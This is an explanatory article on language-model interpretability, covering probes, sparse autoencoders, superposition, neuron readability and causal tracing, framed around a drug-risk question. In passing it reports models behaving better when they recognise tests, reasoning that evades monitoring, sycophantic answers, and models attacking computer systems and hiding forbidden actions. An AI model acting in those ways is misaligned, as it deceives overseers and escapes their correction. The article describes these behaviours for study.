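# What language models know, how they reason and what they aim at: the limits of explanation and ethical use in research

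## Three questions about a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting what comes next in a large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and researchers use them to survey literature, label data, write code and analyse results. No one writes down the rules a model follows to reach an answer, and its developers often cannot explain a particular answer any better than its users can.

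Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a drug raises the risk of a disease, and the model confidently says yes. Checking published trials may settle whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show why the model gave it. Explaining that involves three questions: what the model knows, how it reasoned and what it aimed at.

One question is what knowledge the answer drew on. The yes might rest on clinical trials in the training data, newspaper stories about a lawsuit, facts about a drug with a similar name, or only the wording of the question. A satisfactory account would identify the information and show that altering it would weaken or reverse the yes. Showing that the model contains the trial results is not enough, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use in a given reply. Even if the model's internal state is correct, that does not give the researcher grounds for the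 claim. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes between a model knowing something and a person coming to know it by using the model.

The next question is how the model got from that information to its "yes". It may have compared disease rates in treated and untreated patients, or it may have gone straight from the drug's name to a word that often appears near it. A satisfactory account would give the steps and show how they depend on one another, in enough detail to predict what happens when the researcher changes an input, for instance by swapping the two rates in an abstract pasted into the question.

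The last question is what goal, if any, the answer served. Here, a goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, or an internal representation of such an outcome that guides the behaviour. The goal might be to report accurately, to agree with a researcher who seemed to expect a yes, or to get a high mark from whatever graded the model during training. Telling these apart would require predicting what the model does when they conflict, such as when the trials point to no but the researcher clearly hopes for a yes. An investigation might also find that the answer served no goal.

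Bowman (2023) addressed all three questions in one sentence of *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey, written for readers outside the field, of what developers of these models broadly agreed on. Researchers had crude tests for a few kinds of information inside a model, Bowman wrote, but "as of early 2023, there is no technique that would allow us" to describe satisfactorily the "kinds of knowledge, reasoning, or goals" a model uses when it produces an output. Understanding why requires some idea of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

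### From the question to the yes

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are chunks of text such as whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model will probably split a rare drug name into several tokens. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers; Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B has 126.

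Within a layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the word "risk" comes to reflect which drug and which disease the question is about. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector. The running total at each position, which every layer reads from, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a flat yes on one run and a hedged answer on the next.

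A model's parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every question. Its activations are numbers it computes while processing this question. Anything the model has retained about the drug from training is stored in the parameters, and any use it makes of that information to answer the question passes through the activations.

Most of the parameters' values come from pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of human writing, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual token slightly more probable, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. No step records where a fact came from. A trial report and an angry forum post about the drug both make tiny changes to the same parameters, so the researcher cannot look up the source of the model's "yes".

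Developers then adapt the pretrained model, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens some behaviours and weakens others according to scores from human testers or automatic graders. The question about goals becomes pressing at this stage because training favours answers that score well, and these are usually, but not always, true.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace can help produce the answer. Bowman reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 had been in public use for months before anyone discovered that it did better on hard tasks when asked to write out its reasoning. In the drug case, a trace might cite a trial, compare two rates and conclude yes. It would look like a full account of the reasoning, but traces are often wrong about what produced the answer.

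### Bowman's reasons, and what has changed

Bowman's main argument was about size. A large model has hundreds of billions of connections between its artificial neurons, and it uses some of them many times on a single text. Bowman concluded that any precise explanation of its behaviour was "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". This is persuasive against a complete explanation, but the researcher needs only a short, true statement of what the model's "yes" depended on. Engineers can say why a bridge fell without following every atom in it. Only research can settle whether language models allow comparable summaries.

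The other two reasons concerned the tools available at the time. Techniques that at first seemed to give insight into a model had often turned out to be severely misleading. Asking the model did not solve the problem, because the reasoning that models wrote out did not reliably match how they reached their answers, and their explanations of themselves could be systematically misleading. Both findings are about particular methods, so better methods could overturn them.

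Bowman's sentence describes early 2023, so anyone who applies it to the present needs newer evidence. The field's aims have also changed since then. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internals of the company's models, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One motive was that newer models do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the trace. Demand for explanations based on models' internals has grown partly because the text they write may be becoming less informative.

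### Secrecy, skill and computation without words

A system is opaque when a user or expert cannot say why it gave a particular output. People often call such a system a black box, but the term does not distinguish between the quite different reasons a researcher may be unable to explain an output.

Secrecy is one obstacle to finding out what a model could have learned. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their main models private and disclose little about the training data beyond details such as its size and cutoff date. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek's R1, publish the parameters but not the data. A few projects release everything. Barolo's example is OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2, which had earlier published Dolma, the three-trillion-token text collection used to train the first OLMo models. Web pages make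 up 85.3% of Dolma. With a collection like that, the researcher could search for every sentence that mentions the drug to find out what the model had a chance to learn, though not what it used.

Lack of skill is a separate obstacle. A researcher who does not know about the random draw may take one run as the model's fixed answer. A researcher who has never heard of a knowledge cutoff may assume that the yes reflects a trial published last month. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its training data ended in September 2024, so the model could not have used anything later without a search tool or the paper in the prompt. A better-trained colleague would spot both mistakes, and a short course would prevent them.

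Experts with complete access to a model still cannot put much of its computation into words, and neither disclosure nor training helps with this remaining obstacle. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls models black boxes in this sense. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers can in principle read every parameter and record every activation, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". One cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Another is that models do not keep things in one place, so the fact about the drug may have no single location. Even when there is strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change what the model knows about it by editing a different part. When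 they switch a component off, others may take over its function.

A law that forced companies to publish every parameter would therefore not explain the yes. It would let many more people try.

### From features to beliefs

Some research does find features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a list of features, however long, would leave out what people most need to know. He calls for "propositional interpretability", which means explaining a system in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the drug raises the risk of the disease". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. The explanations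 would take the form "the system believes p" or "the system wants p", where p is a proposition.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. An invented log for the drug case might read as follows, with credence meaning degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Judge (credence 0.6): the drug raises the risk of the disease.
- Judge (credence 0.9): the person asking expects a yes.
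- Goal: the person asking approves of the answer.
- Action: answer yes.

With such a log, the researcher could see at once that the reply's confidence was misplaced. Chalmers also proposes linking each entry to the earlier entries that helped produce it, so that the log would cover the model's reasoning too. No general system of this kind exists, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

One objection is that a program has no mind and so cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers replies by using these terms in a thinner sense. In this sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at another, and such attitudes can help predict a system's behaviour whether or not it has a mind. In a later work, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A more radical objection is that the algorithm already explains everything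 the system does. Chalmers grants that the algorithm may predict behaviour better, but holds that it would not give people reasons they can grasp. That seems right for the researcher with the drug question, since a perfect numerical forecast of the model's "yes" would not help them decide whether to rely on it.

It is harder to tell whether anyone can establish such statements. Suppose a method detects active features for the drug, the disease, risk and increase. That result fits "the drug increases the risk" and "the drug does not increase the risk" equally well. Chalmers gives the example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", which share their concepts. So a method has to recover how the concepts combine. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers reviews, made a start with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from activations. The probes identified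 which person lives in which country in short texts about an invented world, but only for categories chosen in advance.

Identifying a complete proposition that a model represents does not show what attitude the model takes toward it. The model might represent "the drug raises the risk" as true, as the thing the question asks about, or as a claim some newspaper made. *Are language models rational?* stresses that not every representation is a belief, because beliefs have their own standards of correctness. Probes offer little help in finding out what a model wants, because training one requires examples with known labels. Researchers know the facts of a story they wrote themselves, but they have no independent record of a model's goals.

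Anthropic has produced the nearest thing so far to a thought log. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scored better the closer the rebuilt activation came to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. But the descriptions can be false in their details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the scoring also compares each rebuilt activation with a single target, not a set of candidates, so a description can score well without ruling out the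 other candidates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that they cannot check the descriptions against the model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

It is hard to infer a language model's beliefs from its behaviour, because observers are also unsure of its desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict what the system does, whether or not anyone can find a matching state inside it. Knowing any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions helps to reveal the third. This works tolerably well with animals, since hunger and fear are safe guesses about what drives them. A language model, however, will answer yes if it believes the drug is harmful and aims at accuracy, or if it has no view about the drug and aims to please.

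To separate the two, the researcher could ask again and add that several colleagues doubt the link. If the model now answers no, the reason may be flattery. The model may also have changed its estimate, since the colleagues' doubt is evidence about the drug and the beliefs of language models shift with context far more easily than those of people or animals. Or it may have treated the new wording as a cue to play a part. A person's actions would help to decide between these explanations, but a model that only converses does nothing except produce words. Smith and colleagues think that models which act, for instance by writing and running software, may give observers more evidence.

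## Why a model's internal numbers are hard to read

Behaviour alone leaves several explanations open, so many researchers look inside the model instead. The obvious place to start is the neuron, one of the numbers a model computes in the middle of a feed-forward step. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't assume that one neuron stands for the drug and another for the disease. They call such neurons polysemantic. A well-known one, in a model that classifies images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

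### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, the packing of features into too few dimensions. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Suppose the features are medicine, football and French, and that a text can have any combination of them. The values of the two neurons mark a point on a flat sheet, and each feature has an arrow of length 1 on that sheet. Three arrows cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the best arrangement spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

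- medicine: (0.87, 0.5)
- football: (−0.87, 0.5)
- French: (0, −1)

When several features are active, their arrows add up. Multiplying each coordinate of the point by the matching coordinate of a feature's arrow, then adding the two products, gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. For a text about medicine, the football reading is (0.87 × −0.87) + (0.5 × 0.5), or about −0.5.

| Active features | Medicine reading | Football reading | French reading | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
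|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Football | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Medicine and football | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model could represent medicine, football and French as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Those negative readings are interference, and a model can remove them by treating everything below zero as zero. When medicine and football are both active, the readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 still identify the right pair, at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so a French article about football injuries gives readings of zero. The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which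 leave room for many directions that are almost at right angles, so any two features interfere far less than these do.

The neuron columns show why a single neuron is misleading. Neuron 2 has the value 0.5 for both medicine and football. A researcher who collected the texts that activate it would find clinical notes mixed with match reports, and might look for a link between them and find none. Turning all three arrows by the same angle would leave every reading unchanged but give the neurons different mixtures of topics. If superposition is the right account, which topics share a neuron may mean nothing.

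### Sparse autoencoders

From 2023, the main tool for undoing superposition was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations.

1. Encode. The autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes a score for each of many candidate features, usually far more than x has dimensions. Each score f is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with negative results set to zero.
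2. Keep few features active. A penalty on the total of the scores pushes most of them to zero for any given text.
3. Reconstruct. Each candidate feature has a direction d of length 1. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.
4. Label. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature scores highest, and a person or another language model gives it a name.

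Training adjusts the weights and directions to make this quantity small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. If an autoencoder has found the three arrows above and λ is 0.1, a text about medicine gets scores of 1, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.1. A text about medicine and football gets scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstructed arrow is half as long as it should be, which adds 0.25 and brings the loss to 0.35. The penalty also favors scores that are slightly too low. For the text about medicine, a medicine score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.0975, slightly better than the loss from the correct score of 1.

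The reconstruction can miss things that matter a great deal. Researchers can measure this loss by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and checking how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers requires several autoencoders at once, which may reduce performance further. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. Still, whatever the model used to answer yes might be in the part that the autoencoder dropped.

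Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues write that they had measured progress by how closely an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few active features, but nobody knew how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be. They learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

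Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called them "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model. They were worse than probes and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to shift a model's behaviour) at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. This makes sense because a probe learns the wanted concept from labelled examples, while an autoencoder finds it only by chance. Anthropic has kept using autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as valuable and presents a new variant.

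### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as statistically significant predictors of the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

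*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a similar but harder problem. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random parameters. It has learned nothing, so any account of how it learned to do a task must be false. Yet researchers have obtained plausible explanations of such networks from probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on activations.

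In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained probes on 100 versions of BERT with random parameters. No layer of the real BERT did significantly better than the random versions, although the later layers showed an upward trend. The likely reason is that words such as "dreadful" already indicate whether a sentence is favourable, and random layers preserve some information about those words, so a probe's success may show only that the information was in the text.

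Some findings still hold when the trained model is compared with random ones. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. The vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers lowered that to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probes clearly predicted location better from the trained model than from its random counterparts, so training had added something the probes could use.

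Comparing a model with random networks doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when they counted only explanations that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts.

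A small example in the paper shows how this happens, and it also applies to the drug question. Suppose that naming the drug activates two memories, one of a clinical trial and one of a lawsuit, and that either is enough to make the model answer yes. A common test of an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and check whether the output stays the same. "The trial memory produced the yes" passes because the model still answers yes with the lawsuit memory off. "The lawsuit memory produced the yes" passes for the same reason, and "either memory can produce the yes" passes too. Preferring the shortest explanation makes matters worse because it rules out the last one, which is correct, and leaves the two wrong ones tied.

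A different intervention settles which explanation is right. The researcher asks a question that does not name the drug and forces the trial memory on. The model says yes, which rules out the lawsuit-only explanation. Forcing the lawsuit memory on likewise rules out the trial-only explanation. Here the researcher knew which two parts to force. In a large network, redundant routes may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that separate the candidate explanations is an unsolved problem.

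The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should declare three things in advance: which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what forms it may take, and how they will score its errors. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D is the chosen measure of error. If exactly one candidate has the lowest average error, the evidence identifies an explanation. If several tie, researchers should report them all. They should also state how much the result varies with the data and the settings, and test it against explicit alternatives such as a network with random parameters, a partly trained one or shuffled labels. The test against random networks is simple:

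p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, if none of them matches the real one.

According to the paper, many fixes so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, have been statistical remedies under other names. That is a convincing, if limited, reply to anyone who expects better methods to make such remedies unnecessary. But stating uncertainty doesn't reduce it, and the researcher with the drug question may end up with an honest report that two explanations remain.

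### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers believed they could not read neurons directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who had helped establish that belief, gave it up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread their early evidence. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron that fired for cats and cars detected a V shape common to both.

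Language models also look more interpretable than they did. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, which leaves 2 to 4% not yet understood. Cammarata sees neurons adding functions by association, rather than the arbitrary mixtures that superposition predicts. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

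Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on judgement. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the person counting has to decide whether that is one job or three. The scoring methods also differed between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not measured on a single scale.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with firmer tests on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with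 95% accuracy, but this is an easy comparison because random text seldom contains anything close to what a neuron detects. Predicting the neuron's value token by token is harder, and predictions based on the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The team also concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

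*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons the model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser, but an account of how they process a single token has more parts.

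Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support Goodfire's side on one point. They studied what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. To do this they used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the questions that activate it, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

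Both sides may be partly right, because they are often talking about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the feed-forward neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is correct, researchers can read many neurons directly but will still need help reading the vectors that carry information between layers.

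*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether these techniques work on models whose designs are secret. Even readable neurons would not settle which explanation is true. In the example of the trial and the lawsuit, both parts had clear meanings, but the usual test could not show which of them mattered.

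### Two teams change their aims

For years the field's most ambitious goal was to reverse engineer a whole network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had dropped this as its main goal, and Anthropic's team did the same a year later.

DeepMind was motivated partly by disappointment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say the field has had real partial successes, but that these came from incomplete understanding and that anything close to full reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

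The other reason was that newer models show behaviour worth investigating now. The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda notes that the work towards near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to this result.

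Nanda's team at DeepMind now picks a practical goal and finds a measurable task that stands in for it. The team then tries simple methods such as prompting and probes before inventing new ones, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends. It still explores out of curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere. One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have named the uses of their theories in advance, and that choosing projects this way steers people away from deep discoveries. Another answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and says that others should not necessarily stop pursuing it.

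In late 2025, Anthropic's team wrote that "nobody really knows" how language models work internally, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team's old plan was to break a model into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey attributes the change of course more to urgency than to failed methods. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds to Anthropic's worry about unwritten reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside a model when it acted, and they cannot wait for a complete theory of how it works.

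## Finding out what knowledge an answer rests on

Researchers need a clear idea of what to look for to explain the answer to the drug question, but they don't need a complete theory of the model. Someone who says that a model "knows" the drug is harmful could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning in the drug case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | It says yes, and the drug does raise the risk | Compare the answer with published trials |
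| The model holds the information | Its activations differ between true and false statements about the drug | Train a probe on the activations |
| The model uses the information | The yes would weaken or reverse without it | Change the activations and watch the answer |
| The model learned it from an identifiable source | A particular trial report taught it the link | Search the training text, or retrain without the report |

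Correct answers are the easiest evidence of a model's knowledge to collect, but also the weakest. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 multiple-choice questions about events that happened after its release. They first removed every question that any of three versions of the model could answer without seeing the options. The largest version still chose correctly about 44% of the time, although its training data could not have covered the events. Lucky guesses and clues in the options probably explain much of that.

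### What a probe can read

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects the activations that a model computes for many statements with known labels, such as true and false statements about other drugs. If h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in one activation vector, the probe computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p comes out close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself does not change. With an activation of (1.5, 0.5), weights of (2, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

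If the probe also works on statements it was not trained on, the activations contain something that correlates with truth and that a weighted sum can extract. The model's answer may still not depend on it. Suppose the first number in the vector determines the answer, while the second encodes the trial result but no later layer uses it. A probe with weights (0, 4) would recover the trial result perfectly, yet changing the second number would never change the answer.

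A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes accurately detected properties that a model did not need for its task. It also describes how Elazar and colleagues tested for use, by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

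A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though the right one can be recovered from its internal activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to pick one value from about 50 candidates. When it picked the wrong one, a probe on its last layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

### Facts that models hold but do not state

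In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much factual knowledge models hold but don't express in their answers. They asked three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

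They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of writing that answer, or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The measure of knowledge was

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

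One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
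| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers highest, while the model would usually have written "BMW". But the probe gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, so a perfect ranking does not mean high confidence.

Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

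In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) doubt that much of this knowledge is hidden. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them nearly as well, scoring 0.89. The model was so biased towards yes that "yes" outscored "no" even where the gap was smallest. Changing the gap required to count an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

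A badly placed cut-off can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their answers freely, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes. This is more of a problem for studies of this kind, because a probe that seems to detect knowledge may partly be detecting what correct answers look like.

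Companies do not let outsiders probe the internals of their leading models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for hidden facts using only the models' answers. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For instance, a model might say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first writing out reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

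The definitions account for some of that gap, since encoding required only one success and knowledge required four. Even so, if a model responds that it has no information about the drug, the researcher should rephrase the question before concluding that the information is missing.

### Where a fact sits, and where an edit works

Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out whether it uses a piece of information. The best-known method for facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs the same prompt three times.

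1. Clean run. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. Corrupted run. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Restored run. They keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, at a single token and layer, and let the later layers run as usual.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If noise cuts the probability from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.5, that activation carries much of the information the model needs to answer "Seattle".

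Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Feed-forward steps had a much larger effect at that position than attention did. The team concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of that subject's name.

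They tested this by editing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats a matrix W in one feed-forward step as a lookup table. Given a vector k that stands for the Space Needle, the table returns the product Wk. ROME finds a vector v that would make the model say "Paris", then alters W so that Wk = v while changing other entries as little as possible. On a standard test, 99.8% of edits produced the new answer. This looked like good evidence that the facts were stored where tracing had located them.

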